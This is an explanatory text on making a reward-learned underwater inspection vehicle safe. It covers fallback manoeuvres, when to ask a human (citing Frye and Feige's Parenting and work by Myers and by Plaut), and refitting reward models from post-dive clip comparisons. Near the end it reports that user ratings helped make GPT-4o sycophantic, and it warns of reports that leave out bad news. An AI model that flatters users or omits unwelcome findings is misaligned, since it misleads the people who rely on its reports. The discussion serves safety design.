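If Hadfield-Menell's robot uses its starting position as the reference, it tends to stay put when the candidate rewards disagree strongly. This is harmless on a map where nothing moves. But an underwater vehicle that switches off its thrusters in a current of 0.3 metres per second drifts more than a kilometre in an hour and may hit the frame. If it uses its thrusters to hold its position, it drains the battery and may stir up enough silt to block its camera's view.

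Surfacing can also be dangerous. It works in open water, but a vehicle rising from inside the frame hits the top bars. A better default is for the vehicle to back out along the path it just travelled, climb once the sonar shows clear water above, and continue past the frame at a safe height. If the alarm persists, the vehicle surfaces. The default must not depend on the part whose failure triggered it, because a vehicle that has lost its camera, for example, can't use pictures to find its way back.

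The inspectors need to judge these manoeuvres during training. Otherwise the reward models' scores for backing away are guesses, and comparing other routes with backing away doesn't make the vehicle any safer. The owner can stage clips in which the vehicle hovers, backs out or surfaces, in still water and strong currents, with a full battery and a nearly empty one. In the final tests, a program should trigger the default at random moments, including awkward ones such as halfway through a turn beside a weld.

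### Asking a person when unsure

An agent within reach of a person can ask before it acts. *Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019) describes an agent that pauses in unfamiliar surroundings, proposes two actions and asks its trainer which is better. The trainer can reject both. In the default version, the chance of asking is 0.5^f, where f is the number of earlier questions in the same surroundings, so it falls from 100% to 12.5% after three questions. In familiar surroundings, the agent records clips for the trainer to compare later. The agent learns a policy from the trainer's answers without a reward model.

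They tested the method in small grid worlds, with a program as the trainer. In one world, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. The table gives averages over 1,000 trials, up to the point where the agent had learned the best policy:

| Method | Falls into water | Questions before acting | Comparisons of recorded clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | – | – |
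| Recorded clips only | 47 | – | 51 |
| Parenting, default settings | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, cautious settings | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The cautious agent needed about as many answers as the agent that learned only from recorded clips, but it got them before acting and almost never fell in. The vehicle can't get answers in time during a dive, so it has to make its fatal mistakes in the simulator.

Frye and Feige also tested what happens when the supervisor leaves. After 50 questions under supervision, the agent never took a forbidden shortcut in 100 unsupervised trials. In four trials, however, it ran into a wall. The markers that showed the supervisor's presence had disappeared, and this change in the picture was enough to disrupt the policy. In *Parenting autonomous agents for AI Safety*, a blog post published by Faculty, where they worked, they acknowledge that they had not yet tested the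 method in complex environments or established whether it needs few enough human answers to be practical.

Unfamiliarity alone may not justify a question, because the answer may not change the action. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes a robot that estimates how much an answer would improve its next choice. At the frame, route A has the best expected score, 6.0, averaged over the three models. If the vehicle could ask which route is better, it would take route A when model 1 or 2 is right and route B when model 3 is right, for an average of (9 + 8 + 4)/3 = 7.0. The vehicle should therefore ask if the 1-point gain outweighs the burden of interrupting someone. In a driving simulation, this method scored higher with fewer questions than asking at random or whenever uncertainty was high. Myers and colleagues set the threshold for asking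 by trying values until the robot asked about as often as they wanted.

If one of two untried actions leads to permanent success, the other leads to permanent failure, and nothing distinguishes them, no learning algorithm can guarantee the right choice without help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent can come close to its mentor's performance while asking less and less often. Two of these conditions are that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that the mentor answers whenever the agent asks.

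Since no answer can arrive during a dive, the owner has to ask as many of these questions as possible beforehand. A program can pick out the staged scenes where an answer would be most useful, and the inspectors judge them ashore. At sea, the vehicle should prefer actions that keep its other options available. If it takes route B, photographs the frame from outside and records its position, a later dive can still try route A after the inspectors have answered, whereas getting stuck on route A would rule out any later dive.

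### Judging the dive afterwards

With delayed supervision, each dive provides new comparisons. The vehicle records what it observes and does, including alarms and the scores from all the reward models. After it returns, the inspectors compare clips. The owner then refits the reward models, retrains the policy in the simulator, repeats the release tests and sends the vehicle out again.

A 12-hour dive contains 4,320 ten-second clips. If the inspectors judge 60 pairs after each dive, which takes 15 minutes, the owner might divide them as follows (illustrative numbers):

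| Source of the clips | Pairs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Moments with an alarm | 25 | Decide what the vehicle should do there |
| High predicted reward without an alarm | 15 | Find behaviour that all the models overrate |
| Random moments | 20 | Find faults that no signal detects |

For the alarms, the owner can rebuild the scene in the simulator and show the vehicle's actual route beside an alternative from the same starting point. Frye and Feige similarly pair recorded clips that share a starting point but differ in the first action. The simulator also provides an outside view, which the real recording lacks. If the inspectors reject every alternative, the pilot can demonstrate a better one on a cable. Waytowich and colleagues suggest repeating the sequence of demonstration, correction and evaluation whenever an agent has to learn something new, although they report no experiments.

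The recordings are seriously biased because they come only from vehicles that returned. A fault that sinks the vehicle also destroys the evidence. The owner could fit a small recorder that detaches and floats up when the hull floods, and should suspend all dives after an unexplained loss.

How long a fault lasts depends on how quickly the inspectors find it and how quickly the owner acts. Suppose a fault appears in 1% of clips and triggers no alarm. The 20 random pairs contain 40 clips, so the inspectors have a 33% chance of seeing the fault after one dive, and a 4% chance of still not having seen it after eight. If refitting, retraining and retesting then take 19 days and the vehicle dives every second day with the old software, it makes another nine dives with the fault. The owner can avoid those by reinstalling an earlier version without the fault, or by forbidding dives where the fault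 could occur. If ten vehicles ran the same policy, all ten would have the fault, but the inspectors would see 400 random clips after one round of dives and have a 98% chance of seeing it.

Research on language models supports refitting the reward model as the policy changes. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), adapting the reward model to the policy's current answers during training made the policy learn faster and do better on a separate test.

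The OHP-RL experiments from 2026 show that human feedback can teach a robot arm to do a task in a particular way as well as to complete it. Mo and colleagues found that without learning from people's preferences, the arm tended to rush towards a bell and move sideways near it, which risked tipping it over. When it learned from those preferences, it approached from above. But people corrected the arm while it was still training, so the result is only indirect evidence about learning from judgements made after a mission has ended.

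Feedback after release can also make an agent worse, as when user ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The vehicle's customers might give high ratings to reports with attractive pictures and no bad news. A customer's complaint about a crack that the vehicle missed is valuable, but the inspectors should look at the recording before the owner uses any complaint or praise to change the reward model.
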